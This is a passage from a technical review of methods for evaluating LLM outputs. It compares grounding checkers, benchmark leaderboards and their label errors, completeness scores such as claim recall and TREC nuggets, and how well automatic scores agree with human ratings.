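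Their best model, with only 0.4 billion parameters, scored 77.2% when they tuned its threshold for each dataset. With one fixed threshold it scored 75.6%, compared with 73.1% for MiniCheck's version of the same base model and 75.0% for the larger Flan-T5 version. The fixed threshold is the fairer test for a developer who has no labelled data.

In another experiment, they took supported claims that depend on more than one sentence of the source and deleted a necessary sentence. Of the claims that their best model had accepted with the full source, it still accepted 55% after the deletion. MiniCheck's version of the same base model accepted 62%. Even checkers trained on documents with missing facts often accept a claim when the source contains only part of the evidence for it.

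### HalluGuard and ThinknCheck: reasoning before the verdict

MiniCheck and FactCG output a score without an explanation. *HalluGuard* (Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, to reason in writing, give a verdict and justify it from the source. To create the training data, an LLM rewrote about 86,000 web documents in 18 styles and wrote a claim for each. Half of the claims were grounded in the document, a quarter contradicted it and a quarter added outside information.

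Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B then answered each example. Bergeron and colleagues treated the larger model's response as the better one, and kept the pair only if that response's verdict matched the intended label and two other LLMs also preferred it. Training on the remaining 75,360 pairs made Qwen3-4B more likely to produce responses like the better ones.

HalluGuard's average balanced accuracy rose from 73.8% to 75.7%. The gain came mainly from two datasets, WiCE (68.9% to 80.1%) and ClaimVerify (64.8% to 73.6%). On RAGTruth, the dataset closest to HalluGuard's intended use, the score rose only from 83.7% to 84.0%. Qwen3-32B scored 77.6% without special training, so HalluGuard's main advantage over it is its smaller size.

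In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) report a much larger benefit from reasoning. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model on 24,100 claims with short explanations by GPT-4o-mini, keeping only claims on which GPT-4o-mini agreed with the human label. The model scored 78.1%, while a version trained to give only the verdict scored 57.5%. Results were best when explanations were of medium length, perhaps because very long ones tend to accompany difficult claims.

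Reasoning may not be worth 20 points. The version without it had a balanced accuracy of only 21.7% on SciFact, a dataset of scientific claims. Always giving the same verdict would score 50%, so something probably went wrong in that version's training or in how its answers were read. ThinknCheck was also trained on claims from the development half of the benchmark on which Rao and colleagues tested it. MiniCheck-7B didn't have this advantage, so ThinknCheck's lead of 78.1% to 77.4% doesn't establish that it is the better checker on new material.

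Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, found no such benefit. They trained an 8-billion-parameter checker called ClearCheck to answer either directly or after reasoning, and its results were the same both ways. They still consider the reasoning useful because people can read it and spot mistakes.

### LLM-AggreFact and the decision models

All these averages come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that MiniCheck's developers assembled from ten existing datasets. It now has 11 datasets and 29,320 test claims, which people have labelled as supported or unsupported by a given text. The public leaderboard reports the unweighted average of balanced accuracy across the datasets.

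Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, recorded the standings on 15 November 2026. The leader was nimble-v4-max, from Bespoke Labs, with 79.5%. This table compares it with MiniCheck-7B, whose scores Bergeron and colleagues list:

| Dataset | Origin of the claims | Test claims | MiniCheck-7B (2024) | nimble-v4-max (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries by older models | 558 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
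| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries by older models | 558 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | LLM summaries of interviews | 726 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | LLM summaries of meetings | 772 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
| REVEAL | Steps in LLM reasoning | 1,710 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| ClaimVerify | Answers from AI search engines | 1,088 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
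| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from LLM answers | 1,566 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| LFQA | Long answers to questions | 1,911 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| RAGTruth | LLM output from supplied documents | 16,371 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| **Average** | | | **77.4** | **79.5** |

The top five are all *decision models*, a type that several companies released in 2026. A decision model takes a question with a fixed set of possible answers and returns a probability for each answer, without generating text. Given the library passage and the question "Does this text support the statement that students pay half price?", it might return 0.04 for yes and 0.96 for no. An NLI model works similarly but has only one built-in question. Decision models can also route customer requests or check whether a message breaks a policy.

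Cloudflare's Clef (79.0%), Perplexity's Decider and TypeSafe's Jev (both 78.7%), and Liquid AI's d1-ultra (78.5%) rank next after nimble-v4-max. Nimble-v4-max, Clef and Decider have 27 billion parameters each. Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines several models. It scored 79.51%, practically the same as the leader, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%, so the order of the top systems may be largely due to chance.

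### Why two years brought two points

Nimble-v4-max improved on MiniCheck-7B's balanced accuracy by two points on average, but by 6.5 points on RAGTruth, where MiniCheck-7B was 16 points below a perfect score. RAGTruth has more than half of the test claims but counts for only an eleventh of the average. If each dataset were weighted by its size, the average improvement would be about 4.3 points.

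On ExpertQA, by contrast, AlignScore, GPT-4, MiniCheck-7B and the leading decision models all score between 58% and 61%, despite great differences in size and training. Because such different models all stall at about the same level, there is reason to suspect the dataset's labels.

Seo and colleagues examined the labels in a sample of 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including the original 11. Four LLMs checked every claim against its source and explained their verdicts. If at least one disagreed with the human label and three LLM judges found nothing wrong with its explanation, two people reviewed the case. They reviewed 344 claims and found that the label was wrong for 117 and debatable for 159. The LLMs were clearly mistaken about the other 68.

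So at least 6.7% of the sample was mislabelled and 9.1% ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full datasets. Before sampling, they had removed about 42% of the claims because an LLM rated them impossible to verify as written. One such claim, "This is not considered overpopulation", doesn't specify what "this" is.

A typical ambiguous case depends on whether a reader knows that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. Others involve rounding, or a claim that gives a full name when the source gives only part of it. The amount of ambiguity varies by dataset, in line with the scores. Among 100 claims from ExpertQA, 14 were ambiguous, and the number labelled unsupported fell from 50 to 29 after the corrections. For RAGTruth, 7 were ambiguous, and the number labelled unsupported fell only from 50 to 43.

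Correcting the labels changed both the checkers' scores and their ranking. Seo and colleagues scored the checkers by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims. After the corrections, MiniCheck-7B's score rose from 73.4 to 81.2 and that of OpenAI's o1 rose from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck-7B dropped from second place to fifth among nine models.

The procedure may favour LLMs somewhat. Seo and colleagues reviewed a label only where at least one of four LLMs disagreed with it, so a wrong label that all four accepted would have stayed. They left those four out of the ranking, but other LLMs may well make the same mistakes. Still, wrong and debatable labels probably explain much of why the average has barely moved.

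AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported test claims, so misjudging one lowers a checker's score on that dataset by 0.9 points. The test labels are also public, and Hobbs and Hinson can't rule out that some models saw them in training. If some did, the real progress would be smaller than it looks.

### The same score with different errors

Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it catches, and a developer may care much more about one than the other. Hobbs and Hinson tested two unnamed commercial decision models on all 29,320 claims. Averaged over the datasets, one accepted 89.1% of supported claims and caught 66.6% of unsupported ones, while the other accepted 88.4% and caught 66.3%, so both missed about a third of the unsupported claims.

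Even so, many of the claims these checkers flag as unsupported are false positives, because most claims are supported. RAGTruth has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. The first model caught 78.9% of the unsupported claims, about 1,000, but also flagged 7.3% of the supported ones, about 1,100. So more than half of its flags were wrong, even though it does well on this dataset.

Two checkers with similar scores may flag different claims. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared MiniCheck-7B, which averaged 77.4% on the development data, with GPT-4 Turbo, which averaged 76.2%. On 5 of 14 datasets (counting RAGTruth as four), fewer than half of the claims flagged by at least one model were flagged by both. On ExpertQA, the two had the same balanced accuracy, but GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B's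 figures were nearly the reverse.

Two checkers with the same balanced accuracy can give very different estimates of how often an LLM makes things up. On TofuEval-MediaSum, GPT-4 Turbo understated the room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while a smaller MiniCheck model overstated it by 11.2. A developer who relied on either one would get a badly wrong error rate, and couldn't tell from the benchmark score whether it was too high or too low.

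Godbole and Jia also tested the effect of splitting long sources by having MiniCheck-7B read them in chunks of 500 tokens. When the claim's wording drew on more than one chunk, splitting changed more than 10% of the verdicts from supported to unsupported on 8 of 11 datasets.

### Small checkers and frontier LLM judges

In 2024, the argument for small checkers was that they cost less. MiniCheck's developers spent $107 checking about 13,000 claims with GPT-4. Their Flan-T5 model checked them for the equivalent of $0.24 and scored only 0.6 points lower. Prices have changed since then, but a small model that outputs one number still needs far less computation than a large one that writes out its reasoning.

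On LLM-AggreFact, frontier models have only a slight lead in accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson ran an unnamed frontier LLM on a sample of 2,992 test claims, and it scored 79.6%, against 78.7% and 77.8% for the two decision models. The LLM was much stricter than the decision models, accepting 79.7% of supported claims and rejecting 79.5% of unsupported ones. Each model received only one prompt, so another wording might change the comparison.

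The gap is wider on the corrected labels. Seo and colleagues raised o1's macro F1 from 85.4 to 88.7 by putting nine worked examples in its prompt, while MiniCheck-7B scored 81.2. Most of the difference came from claims that require several steps of reasoning. On CoverBench, which includes financial tables and other structured data, o1 scored 75.1 and MiniCheck-7B 59.3. On the claims from the original 11 datasets, they scored 85.4 and 82.0. ClearCheck, trained partly on artificial multi-step claims, scored 83.8 overall, which narrowed the gap.

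Small checkers can also struggle in unfamiliar fields. *FISCAL* (Sharma, Saberi and colleagues, 2025) tested MiniCheck-7B on artificial claims about financial figures and found it 71.7% accurate. After training on 14,304 similar examples, it reached 86.7%, close to GPT-4o's 89.5%. Results on a developer's own artificial data tend to overstate the benefit of the method that produced it, and the improvement was smaller on FinDVer, a financial dataset made by others, where accuracy rose from 69.2% to 75.6%.

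In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) trained small models to give a verdict, quote the evidence, name the type of error and suggest a correction. Their better model identified error types with a balanced accuracy of 92.3% on their own benchmark, compared with 49.1% for GPT-5. But the training data and the benchmark came from the same process for inserting errors. On FRANK, an older dataset of summaries, with only the supported/unsupported distinction scored, their model's lead was much smaller, at 77.2% to GPT-5's 76.5%.

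### Vectara's hallucination leaderboard

A prominent use of grounding checkers is ranking LLMs. Vectara, a company that builds RAG systems, has LLMs summarise a set of documents and uses its own checker, HHEM, to check each summary against its document. An LLM's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that HHEM classifies as unsupported.

Hobbs and Hinson report that in the table of 22 October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro.

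Newer models may add more unsupported material to their summaries, but the checker could also account for part of the difference. Godbole and Jia found that the checkers they tested often rejected supported claims that paraphrased the source heavily. If HHEM does this too, it will assign higher hallucination rates to LLMs that reword more freely. Such errors distort a ranking because they affect some LLMs more than others. On the news summaries in RAGTruth, for example, GPT-4 Turbo's estimate of the error rate was off by 7.3 percentage points for small LLMs but by only 0.8 for large ones.

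*FaithBench* (2024) tested hallucination detectors on difficult material from Vectara's leaderboard. According to *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), it used the 75 articles whose summaries the detectors disagreed about most often, and included summaries of each by ten LLMs. Human annotators could mark a passage as "questionable" or "benign" instead of simply hallucinated. The detectors were only around 50% accurate.

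That figure is a poor guide to how well detectors do on ordinary summaries. When two detectors give opposite verdicts, one must be wrong, so choosing such cases guarantees low scores. *FaithBench* also found that its ranking of the LLMs largely agreed with an existing hallucination leaderboard, so a checker can rank LLMs reasonably well while failing on many individual summaries.

Stronger models do better on these hard cases. With a prompting method called FaithJudge, OpenAI's o3-mini reached a balanced accuracy of 84.0% on *FaithBench*, GPT-4o reached 79.5%, and Llama-3.1-8B reached 60.8%. When detectors disagree, a capable LLM judge may therefore be more useful than another small checker.

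## Scoring completeness

An answer can be fully grounded and still leave out much of what the user asked for, as the library answer does when it gives only the weekday hours. To detect the omission, an evaluator needs a separate statement of what the answer should contain.

*Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) showed how a system could exploit a groundedness score. In a test on ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous questions that each need several short answers, one system copied the first two sentences of the top search result and cited that result. An NLI model classified 98.7% of the copied sentences as supported by their citations, compared with 73.6% of ChatGPT's sentences. But the copied text contained only 18.9% of the required short answers, while ChatGPT's responses contained 40.4%.

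### What counts as complete

A reference answer is the simplest standard for completeness. It usually comes from one person, who chose some facts and left out others that might have been just as suitable.

A list of required facts makes the standard explicit. An evaluator can see which fact is missing and can mark some facts as optional. But good lists take a lot of work. TREC, a series of evaluation contests run by the US standards institute NIST, added a track for RAG systems in 2024. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025) report in *The Great Nugget Recall* that the track's assessors needed about 2.5 hours per question to write a list from scratch.

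The natural way to score a summary's completeness is to check it against the important content of the source, which doesn't require anyone to write a reference answer. Someone still has to decide what is important, and for an answer, what is important depends on the question.

These standards overlap in practice. Evaluators often break a reference answer into a list of claims, and the TREC organisers build their lists from source documents.

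### BERTScore recall against a reference

BERTScore recall takes little compute but measures completeness only roughly. It finds the best match in the answer for each token of the reference, then averages the similarity scores. If the reference gives weekday and Saturday hours but the answer gives only the weekday hours, "Saturdays" in the reference can still match "weekdays" in the answer, and "10" can match "9", so the omission lowers the score less than it should. The score also doesn't identify the missing fact.

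Using embeddings doesn't necessarily improve on counting words. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research in which word recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, agreed with human judgments better than BERTScore recall did. In the paper's own test on 396 answers, word recall had a Spearman correlation of 0.57 with human labels of correctness, compared with 0.44 for a method that used a small Llama 3 model to compare individual statements.

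The questions in that test came from Natural Questions, a dataset of search queries. Many have short factual answers, and word overlap also did fairly well on such answers in *CUS-QA*.

### Reversing the direction of entailment

An NLI model can check for each required fact separately. The answer becomes the premise and each fact becomes a hypothesis, which reverses the direction used for groundedness. With a for the answer and f₁, …, f_K for the required facts, the score is:

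coverage = (1/K) Σₖ P(a entails fₖ)

If the evaluator converts each probability to yes or no, the score is the share of required facts that the answer entails, often called *claim recall*.

This direction suits NLI models fairly well because each hypothesis is a single short fact, and Schuster and colleagues found that long hypotheses cause more trouble than long premises. But short answers can be a problem. "Yes, from 10 to 1" doesn't entail "Harwick library opens from 10 to 1 on Saturdays" unless the premise also includes the question.

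A wrong fact lowers coverage as much as a missing one. "It opens from 10 to 2 on Saturdays" doesn't entail the right hours, and neither does an answer that never mentions Saturdays. A developer can tell the two apart by the contradiction probability, which should be high only for the wrong hours.

ALCE, Gao and colleagues' benchmark for answers with citations, uses claim recall on ELI5, a dataset of questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. An early OpenAI model turned each human answer into three claims, and an NLI model with 11 billion parameters checked whether the system's answer entailed each one. ChatGPT's answers and copies of the top search result had similar ROUGE-L scores (20.6 and 19.1), but clearly different claim recall (12.0% and 3.0%).

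Gao and colleagues also checked both steps by hand. Of 120 generated claims, 112 were relevant to the question and faithful to the human answer. The NLI model's verdicts matched human labels for 80% of 120 answer-claim pairs. Most claims were missing from most answers, which makes the 80% figure less reassuring. If the true rate of entailment in the sample was near 12%, a checker that always returned "no" would have matched the human labels 88% of the time.

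### Claim recall, claim precision and F1

*RAGChecker* compares the answer and the reference in both directions. An LLM splits both texts into claims and then checks each claim against the other text:

recall = reference claims that the answer entails / all reference claims

precision = answer claims that the reference entails / all answer claims

F1 is their harmonic mean, as in BERTScore. Suppose that the librarian's reference contains five facts:

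1. The library opens from 9 to 5 on weekdays.
2. It opens from 10 to 1 on Saturdays.
3. Residents join for free.
4. Other people pay £20.
5. The fee is yearly.

Here are the scores of three answers:

| Answer | Claims | Correct claims | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opens 9 to 5 on weekdays." | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| "It opens 9 to 5 on weekdays and 10 to 1 on Saturdays. Residents join free, and students pay half price." | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
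| "It opens 9 to 5 on weekdays and 10 to 1 on Saturdays. Residents join free, others pay £20 a year, and students pay half price. The building dates from 1911, has free Wi-Fi and a children's room, and stands next to a café." | 10 | 5 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The longest answer has perfect recall, although half of its claims are irrelevant or invented. Adding text can raise recall but can't lower it, as long as the checker works correctly and the new text doesn't contradict the old. A system could therefore raise its score by including everything it retrieved.

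F1 penalizes this, but it gives the last two answers the same score. One omits the fee for non-residents, and the other includes every required fact plus five extra claims. Reporting precision and recall separately distinguishes them. Precision here also differs from groundedness, since the source supports the date 1911 but the reference doesn't mention it.

Whether to penalise extra content depends on the purpose of the evaluation. Ispas and colleagues recommend recall when the evaluator wants to know whether an answer contains specific information, and F1 when the answer should resemble the reference in structure. Their example is a question about Einstein's country of birth. If the reference answer is "Germany" and an LLM adds the country's population, recall ignores the addition and F1 penalises it. A word limit, such as the 400-word maximum in TREC's RAG track, is another way to discourage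 padding.

*RAGChecker* also checks the reference's claims against the retrieved passages, which helps locate the cause of an omission. Confusingly, it reserves the name "claim recall" for this retrieval score. With the better of two retrievers, the passages contained 83.5% of the reference claims on average, but GPT-4's answers contained only 53.0%. Most of the omissions therefore arose when GPT-4 wrote the answer, not during retrieval.

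The same experiment confirms that groundedness is a poor guide to completeness. With that retriever, the larger Llama 3 model had the highest groundedness, 95.9% compared with 92.9% for GPT-4. But its answers contained 50.4% of the reference claims, slightly fewer than GPT-4's. GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it wrote many of the reference answers by expanding short human ones.

### TREC's lists of vital and optional facts

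The TREC organisers call required facts *nuggets*, a method that dates from a 2003 contest. They label a fact "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is useful but not essential. In 2024, Pradeep and colleagues automated the method in three steps:

1. GPT-4o read the relevant documents and kept updating a list of up to 30 short facts.
2. It labelled each fact vital or okay, and the software kept the 20 most important.
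3. It compared the list with each system's answer and marked every fact as fully, partly or not covered.

The main score is strict:

strict vital score = vital facts fully covered / all vital facts

Suppose the first four library facts are labeled "vital" and the yearly basis of the fee is labeled "okay". The second answer in the table above covers three of the four vital facts, so its strict vital score is 0.75 instead of the 0.60 it gets when all five facts count equally.

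An answer gets no credit for a fact it only partly covers. If it says the library is open "on Saturday mornings" without giving the hours, it scores the same on that fact as an answer that omits Saturdays. TREC is more lenient when checking citations, giving half credit to a passage that supports part of a sentence. Half credit would be fairer to vague answers, but it would also reward an answer that is vague about everything.

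The vital label corrects only roughly for differences in importance. An answer that omits the Saturday hours may inconvenience a visitor, while an answer about a drug that omits the maximum dose could be dangerous. If both facts are labelled vital, they count the same. How a list divides facts also affects their weight. If the library list combined "Other people pay £20" and "The fee is yearly" into one fact, the second answer's recall would rise from 3/5 to 3/4 even though the answer is the same.

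The 2025 track used longer requests with several parts and added a coarser score. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes how assessors linked each fact to a subtopic of the request. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully states at least one of its facts, even an optional one.

In their example, a request about sport has three vital facts and two optional ones, spread across four subtopics. The answer fully states one vital fact, that athletes' pay is unequal, and one optional fact, that sport builds community identity. Its strict vital score is therefore 0.33, but it covers two of the four subtopics. In the assessors' own scoring, the best system had a strict vital score of 0.39 and covered 70% of subtopics. An answer can therefore cover most subtopics while omitting much of what the assessors considered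 essential.

### How closely the scores match human judgements

*RAGChecker* has one of the few direct tests of completeness scores. Its developers took eight RAG systems, which form 28 pairs, and chose one question per pair in each of ten domains. For each of the resulting 280 pairs of answers, two annotators rated which answer was more complete, on a five-point scale from significantly better to significantly worse. The developers then correlated these preferences with the difference between the two answers' scores:

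| Score | What it compares | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGChecker | Claims of the answer and the reference | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Ragas answer similarity | Embeddings of the answer and the reference | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| ROUGE-L | Words of the answer and the reference | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| BERTScore | Tokens of the answer and the reference | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Ragas answer relevance | The question and questions generated from the answer | 0.09 | 0.14 |
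| Ragas faithfulness | Claims of the answer and the source | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Correlation between the two annotators | | 0.72 | 0.68 |

Scores that use the reference measured completeness far better than those that don't. Groundedness and Ragas answer relevance had almost no relation to completeness, although Ragas's developers intended answer relevance to penalise incomplete answers.

Surprisingly, the cosine similarity of two embeddings did about as well as claim-by-claim checking, with a lower Pearson but a higher Spearman correlation. With 280 pairs, each correlation has a sampling error of about 0.04, so the order of the top two methods is uncertain. Unlike cosine similarity, checking claims shows which fact is missing. BERTScore did worse than ROUGE-L, which is another reason to doubt that matching tokens by embedding helps with completeness.

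The test somewhat favours scores that use the reference. To help them, the annotators were given critiques in which GPT-4 compared each answer with the reference. These critiques probably drew their attention to the reference's claims and may have increased agreement between annotators.

In a larger test of automatic fact lists in 2024, Pradeep and colleagues compared fully automatic scores for 45 TREC submissions with scores from NIST's assessors. For 36 questions, the assessors edited lists that GPT-4o had drafted and then checked the answers by hand. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.887, which means that both put about 94% of pairs of systems in the same order. For another 20 questions, assessors wrote the lists from scratch, and the correlation fell to 0.727. The smaller number of questions accounts for some of the drop. Assessors who edit a machine's draft may also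 end up with a list closer to the machine's own.

Agreement was much weaker for individual answers. The correlation averaged 0.490 when Pradeep and colleagues ranked the systems separately on each of the 36 questions, and it was 0.328 when they pooled every answer to every question. They conclude that the fully automatic method is inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

When assessors edited the lists and GPT-4o only checked the answers against them, the average correlation within a question rose to 0.662 and the pooled correlation to 0.599. Editing took about an hour per question, but the same list can be used for every system, so this is a sensible use of limited human time.

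An LLM's scores can still be too high or too low overall. In 2024, GPT-4o was stricter than the assessors. On the 36 questions with edited lists, it marked 27% of facts as fully covered, while the assessors marked 36%. In 2025, GPT-4.1 was more generous than the assessors. For the 20 systems that Upadhyay and colleagues scored both ways with the same lists, its strict vital scores averaged 0.34 and the assessors' averaged 0.25. Every system scored higher with GPT-4.1, but 171 of the 190 pairs of systems were in the same order. A completeness score of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which checker produced it, even when the ranking is reliable.

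Results from medicine depend heavily on the text used for comparison. In *Automated Evaluation Can Distinguish the Good and Bad AI Responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2025) had 28 systems answer 100 patients' questions about hospital stays in about 75 words each. Three experts judged whether each response answered the question fully, partly or not at all. When BERTScore compared the responses with answers written by clinicians, its ranking of the systems had a Kendall correlation of 0.52 to 0.56 with the experts' ranking, depending on how the researchers combined the ratings. For ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words, the correlation was 0.41 to 0.44.

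Comparing responses with the important sentences of the patient's clinical note gave very different results. BLEU, for example, correlated at about −0.39 with the experts' ranking. Responses received low ratings mainly because systems rephrased the note without addressing the question, which keeps word overlap high. Important content from the source is therefore a poor standard for judging answers to a specific question.

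BERTScore did better than word overlap in the clinical study but worse in *RAGChecker*'s test, so neither result settles which measures completeness better. The clinical study ranks whole systems, and its rating combines completeness with relevance. It also uses short answers to questions, which are weak evidence about clinical summaries because summaries have to cover much more of a patient's record.

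### Good answers that the list doesn't anticipate

Good answers to an open question can differ in content, which is a problem for both BERTScore and lists of required facts. If the list for "Why is the sky blue?" includes a fact about sunsets, an answer that instead describes how human eyes respond to colour loses credit for leaving out sunsets and gets none for the fact about eyes.

In ALCE's tests, ChatGPT's ELI5 answers contained only 12% of the required claims, yet people rated the tested systems' answers 3.5 to 3.6 out of 5 for helpfulness on average. The raters may have missed omissions, but many answers probably contained useful content beyond the three claims required of each. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the claims may not cover all possible answers.

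TREC reduces the problem by collecting facts from many relevant documents instead of one person's answer. The resulting list is broader, but a fact that appears in none of the documents still gets no credit. A longer list can also include more than a reader wants. For questions that ask for a list, such as the films of a particular actor, ALCE gives full recall to any answer with at least five correct items, because users often want only a few examples.

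## Agreement with human ratings of LLM answers

LLM-AggreFact and similar benchmarks test how well a score checks single claims. Developers also need to know whether a score matches human judgments of whole answers, and studies of this have had very different results. In one study, a small entailment model agreed with human verdicts as well as GPT-4o did, while in another, embedding similarity had almost no relation to human ratings.

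### An entailment score that matched GPT-4o

Balamurali and Cheng (2025), in *Revisiting NLI*, built a dataset called DIVER-QA to test scoring methods on the wordy answers that modern LLMs give. They took 120 questions from each of five existing datasets: AdversarialQA, SQuAD, MedQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA. The questions range from quiz trivia to medical exams, and the reference answers are usually a name, a number or a short phrase. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two sizes of Llama 3, Mixtral-8x7B and Phi-3-mini each answered all 600 questions, giving 3,000 answers.

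Three of five annotators judged whether each answer matched the reference, and the majority decided. Two of the five were high-school students. The annotators needed no expertise because they only had to compare two texts. Any two of them usually agreed on more than 95% of the answers, and the lowest agreement between any pair on one model's answers was 88%.

The entailment score uses the answer as the premise and the reference as the hypothesis, with the question in front of both. For example, the premise might be "question: When does the library open on Saturdays? answer: Doors open at 10, an hour later than on weekdays", and the hypothesis "question: When does the library open on Saturdays? ground truth: 10". Repeating the question turns "10" into a claim that an NLI model can test.

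Like claim recall, the score checks for required content and ignores additions. The annotators had much the same task, so the results are evidence about correctness and completeness, but not about whether the method would detect an invented student discount.

Balamurali and Cheng also tried a second version, NLI+lex, to help with correct answers buried in long text. It adds a flag that is 1 if the reference appears word for word in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. A logistic regression combines the two signals:

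z = w₁ × entailment probability + w₂ × flag

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

They fitted the weights on 5,000 other questions from HotpotQA and counted an answer as correct if P(correct) was above 0.5. The printed formula can't be complete, because with positive weights z is never negative, so P(correct) never falls below 0.5 and practically every answer would pass. The regression presumably also had a constant term. The flag is crude too, since a reference of "10" appears in any answer that mentions the year 2010.

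These are the main results:

| Score | Accuracy | Matthews correlation | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI+lex | 84.5% | 0.66 | 83% | 88% |
| NLI | 83.6% | 0.65 | 81% | 91% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 83.6% | 0.64 | 82% | 87% |
| BEM | 82.3% | 0.55 | 87% | 68% |
| Llama-3.1-8B as judge | 56.2% | 0.00 | 63% | 37% |
| BERTScore | 48.8% | 0.25 | 33% | 91% |
| ROUGE-L | 28.6% | 0.06 | 2% | over 99% |

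The last two columns are estimates from the published accuracy and F1 figures. ROUGE-L rejected nearly every answer and was right 28.6% of the time, which implies that about 27% of the answers were wrong and 73% were correct. Accepting every answer would therefore have been about 73% accurate, compared with 48.8% for BERTScore.

### How far to trust the DIVER-QA result

The entailment scores and GPT-4o are practically tied. NLI+lex leads GPT-4o by 0.9 percentage points, or 27 answers out of 3,000, and most of that lead comes from the flag. The abstract reports 89.9% accuracy for GPT-4o and says NLI+lex matches it, but neither method exceeds 84.5% in the results table. The table is the safer source because its accuracy, F1 and Matthews figures are consistent with one another.

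Balamurali and Cheng also made both LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, output a single 1 or 0 without reasoning first. They blame this restriction for Llama-3.1-8B's verdicts being no better than chance. The result therefore shows that a small NLI model can match a 2024 LLM answering in one token. A current model with time to reason would probably do better.

The comparison with BERTScore is even weaker. A regression set the threshold for NLI+lex, but Balamurali and Cheng counted any BERTScore above 0.5 as "correct", and 0.5 has no special meaning on that scale. At this threshold, BERTScore rejected 91% of the wrong answers but accepted only about a third of the correct ones, so a lower threshold might well have raised its Matthews correlation.

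BERTScore also did not receive the question as input, whereas the four best methods in the table all did. One HotpotQA question asks whether two film-makers had the same nationality, and the reference is "yes". Mistral-7B replied that both were American, without using the word "yes". A method that compares only the reply with "yes" has almost no information for judging whether the reply is correct.

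The yes/no labels from BERTScore and BLEURT matched on all 3,000 answers. Balamurali and Cheng attribute this to converting both scores to labels at a threshold of 0.5, but two different models should differ on at least a few borderline answers, so a mistake in the code seems more likely. The figure of 0.25 is therefore poor evidence of how well BERTScore can do.

Accuracy also differed between the question sets, which the average doesn't show. The best methods were more than 90% accurate on SQuAD but only 65% to 74% on MedQA. Balamurali and Cheng took the first questions in each set that gave a good spread of question types, rather than choosing at random.

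### Weaker agreement on long answers

Long answers have given less consistent results. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) studied German law exams, in which a candidate receives a set of facts and must write a full solution that names the legal rule, defines its terms, applies them to the facts and states the result. For each of 15 cases, the researchers selected one solution by a person working without AI, one by a person using AI and one by an LLM. Three graders scored each of the 45 solutions out of 100 without knowing who or what had written it.

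Scores based on word overlap with the expert's reference solution correlated well with the average grade. The Pearson correlation was 0.72 for METEOR, 0.70 for BLEU and 0.68 for ROUGE, but only 0.32 for the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings. An LLM judge, GPT-5.4-mini with a detailed grading scheme, reached 0.76, only slightly higher than METEOR.

Nagl and colleagues suggest that word overlap works well because these exams have a fixed form. Good solutions cite the same statutes and follow the same four steps, so they share many phrases with the reference. The graders could also see the reference solution. Sentence embeddings are at a disadvantage because a single vector has to represent a text of perhaps 1,500 words, and nearly any solution to a case covers the same subject as the reference.

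The correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 solutions. Assuming the solutions are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.51 to 0.82 for BLEU and 0.03 to 0.56 for sentence embeddings. Length may explain part of BLEU's correlation, since controlling for it weakened the correlations of the word-based scores but did not eliminate them. Only 15 of the 45 solutions came from an LLM working alone.

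Entailment did poorly on summaries of clinical trials. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarise 200 trials for doctors, patients and insurers, producing 1,800 summaries. A small NLI model estimated the probability that the trial record entailed each sentence of a summary, and the summary's score was the mean of these probabilities. One annotator rated 51 record-summary pairs from 1 to 3 on six qualities, including factual accuracy and the absence of unsupported claims.

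The score had a Spearman correlation of 0.30 with the overall rating (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.53). It was the best of the three NLI scores that Williams tried, but the correlation would not be statistically significant after correcting for three tests. For unsupported claims, the most common fault in the summaries, the correlation was −0.06.

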